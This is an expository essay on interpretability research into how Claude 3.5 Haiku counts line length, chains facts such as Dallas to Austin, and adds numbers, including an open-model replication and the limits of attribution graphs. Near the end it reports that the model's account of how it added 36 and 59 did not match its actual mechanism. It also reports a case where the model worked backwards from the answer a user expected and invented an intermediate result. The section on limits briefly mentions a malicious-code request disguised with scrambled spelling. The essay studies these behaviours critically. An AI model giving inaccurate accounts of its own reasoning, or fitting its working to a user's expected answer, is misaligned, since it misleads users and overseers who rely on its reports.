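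The argument doesn't show how the model combines the quantities. It could subtract 42 from 50 and compare the remaining 8 with 10, or add 42 and 10 and compare 52 with 50. Both methods would produce the same line breaks. The model also doesn't have to carry a count from word to word, because, like Othello-GPT, it has its whole input available at every step.

### The count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first looked for these quantities with probes and patching, without success. They hadn't thought to separate the count from the width, they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks, and their first probes assumed that the count lay along a straight line. An analysis of the task like the one above would have corrected the first mistake but not the other two.

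Gurnee and colleagues made progress with an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contribute to a single prediction. A feature here is a pattern of activation found by a method similar to a sparse autoencoder. On the last word before the line break, two of the active features responded to the position in the line, one at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at roughly 45 to 65. A wider search found ten such features, and those that respond at higher counts cover wider ranges. They compare these features to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that each fire when the mouse is in a particular place.

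They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the 150 averages, and within those dimensions the counts lay in order along a twisting curve. A linear probe had explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count (*R*² = 0.985). That result fits a curve as well as a straight line, because a linear probe measures position along only one direction, and a curve can rise steadily in that direction while bending in all the others.

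Several attention heads build the count together, each copying information from earlier tokens to the current one. For about four tokens after a line break, one head in the first layer takes information from that break and contributes an estimate of around 16 characters, because tokens are about four characters long on average. After that it draws on several recent tokens, raises its estimate, and corrects it if those tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Other heads make this switch at different points in the line. The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The model therefore starts from something like a token count and refines it into a character count.

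### Comparing the count with the width

Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the width. How much information a head takes from each earlier token depends on a score, computed by multiplying pairs of numbers, one from the current token and one from the earlier token, and adding up the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, this score would be a poor way to compare them. With 42 characters written, it would be 2,100 for a width of 50 and 4,200 for a width of 100, so it would be higher for the line with more room left.

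A curve avoids this problem. In a simplified version, counts and widths both lie on a circle, with two degrees for each character, so a count of 45 lies at 90° and a width of 50 at 100°. If a head turns all the counts forward by 10°, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50, and a count of 95 with a width of 100. The score is then highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. On a plain circle this peak would be very blunt, because an error of one character would lower the score only from 1 to 0.9994. The model's curve bends through six dimensions, which separates neighbouring counts better.

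The boundary heads in a layer rotate the counts by different amounts, so they respond most at different distances from the end of the line. One head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters are left, but the combined output of three heads distinguishes all the distances that matter. The output of a single head lies almost on a straight line, so after finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others.

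Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues drew such a boundary in three dimensions. Given one place where the line should break and another where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. The model therefore subtracts to find the number of characters remaining, then compares it with the length of the next word. The line breaks alone had not shown whether it did this.

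Researchers could infer the quantities from the model's behaviour, but not the curve or the division of work between heads. The curve may result from having to keep many values apart in a few dimensions. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each point attract its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repel the rest, and got a similar rippled curve. Any network with this constraint might therefore develop a similar shape, whether or not it breaks lines.

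### Moving the line break

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. They also replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum." line with other counts, by subtracting the average activations for the true count and adding those for the new one. If the account is right, the model should write the word when the count is 40 or lower, because the word needs 10 characters and the line holds 50. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution in the number of characters remaining also shifted the prediction.

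Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers find an error they would have had no reason to expect from the task alone. Some of the counting heads, which normally look back to the previous line break, look back to the string @@ in listings of changes to program code, where @@ marks the start of a changed passage. So the researchers inserted @@ into the "aluminum." text without changing the length of the line. The heads then looked back to both the @@ and the line break, and the model became much less likely to start a new line.

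The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, most of which lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly programming symbols, such as >> and ||, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. Errors made by ants on stilts revealed how ants measure distance, but here the researchers knew the mechanism first and used it to predict the error. Testing the model only on ordinary prose would probably never have revealed it.

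Gurnee and colleagues still don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

### Line breaks in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a partial replication on models whose weights are public. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, checked how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to read the count from each layer.

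| Model | Line breaks predicted | *R*² of the best probe | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 (four sizes; probe on one) | 12.3–19.7% | 0.36 | 6 |

The better models also represented the count along a smooth curve, so the curve isn't unique to Claude. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, which T-Tech attributes to differences in the training text. The probe scores are a poor guide to behaviour, since the two Pythia models score almost the same, but one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks as the other.

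T-Tech found the strongest signal in later layers than Gurnee and colleagues did, perhaps partly because it used a single line width. If every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, and a linear probe can't tell the two apart. A probe in a middle layer may therefore be detecting the result of comparing the count with the line width, instead of the count itself. T-Tech also made no interventions, so the replication confirms the geometry but not how Claude uses it.

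### The capital of the state containing Dallas

On other tasks, a model's answers don't show whether it took intermediate steps. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to connect Dallas directly with Austin. A list pairing each city with its state capital would give the same answers as the two steps.

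Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this with an attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Between its attention steps, a transformer has blocks of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. The researchers train a replacement model that swaps these blocks for a transcoder with up to 30 million features. For each prompt, they keep the attention from the original run and add corrections wherever the features' output differs from the neurons'. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts, and each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. Finally, they remove the minor parts of the graph and group features with similar meanings by hand.

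In the graph for Dallas, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Some arrows also ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in Claude itself.

| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Capitals of other states |
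| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Something that isn't a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a model that relied only on a direct connection would have still answered "Austin". But the direct connection also exists, and the swap doesn't show how much each route contributes without the intervention. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

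Lindsey and colleagues found a similar step in a medical example. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. These are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* points out that a list of active features wouldn't show which route the model took, because that also depends on which features activate which. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. Decreased appetite would fit a gallbladder disorder, a diagnosis already among the active features, so the suppression seems to have removed one diagnosis without disrupting the model in general.

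### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds two-digit numbers correctly, and again the answers don't reveal the method. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found three main parallel pathways. Two work with approximate sizes, one more roughly than the other, and together they put the sum near 92. The third uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

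The last-digit feature acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof that the network needs an intermediate step like this. A neuron adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a neuron were active exactly when two digits add up to 5. If *f* is the contribution of the first digit and *g* that of the second, then *f*(1) + *g*(4) and *f*(2) + *g*(3) must both pass the threshold. The same four contributions also make up *f*(1) + *g*(3) and *f*(2) + *g*(4), so at least one of these must pass it too, and the neuron would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This is a necessity argument like those about line breaks, but it depends on knowing how neurons work as well as what the model does.

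When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway failed but the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit a similar explanation, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The answer 98 is also consistent with the method taught in schools, because 39 + 59 is 98. The estimate near 92 hardly depended on the last digits, which is better evidence against that method, because carrying a 1 makes the tens digit depend on them.

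A test on a different task supports the account. The same feature was active when the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in this conversational form and found the same pathways as before. The reply is partly right, since the model does combine 6 with 9, but they found nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. If so, its reply is mainly evidence about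 how people describe addition.

In another of their examples, the model worked backwards from the answer a user expected and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it. Neither example shows how often a model's account of its method is wrong. A model can also use working that it writes out before it answers, unlike an explanation it gives afterwards. Even so, an investigator should treat a model's account of its method as behaviour to be explained, and check it against interventions where she can.

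### What attribution graphs leave out

The replacement model is only an approximation. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model without corrections for a smaller, 18-layer network, using prompts that the network completed correctly but without much confidence. The replacement model and the network agreed on the most likely next token only half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features' output differed from the neurons' by an average of 21.7 per cent on a standard measure of error. This difference appears in a graph as error nodes, which influence other parts but have no explanation. For a request for malicious code disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly everything on the scrambled words was error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

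The corrections make the replacement model match the original on the given prompt, but the two may still respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two models' responses were fairly similar one layer after a change and diverged further with each later layer. Some apparent confirmations are also guaranteed, because the usual way of changing a feature fixes how the layers up to a chosen point react. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model actually outputs, such as "Sacramento".

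The graphs also take attention as given. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer only to a feature for text that follows "(B)", and didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found features that seem to respond to the correct option, but their account of how the model uses them is partly conjecture. The model also compares count and width through attention, so Gurnee and colleagues had to extend the method to show which pairs of features made a head attend to an earlier line break.

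Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The interventions are good evidence for the circuits proposed in those examples, though other circuits might also fit. It is still unknown how often the model takes a step like the one through Texas on questions of this kind.
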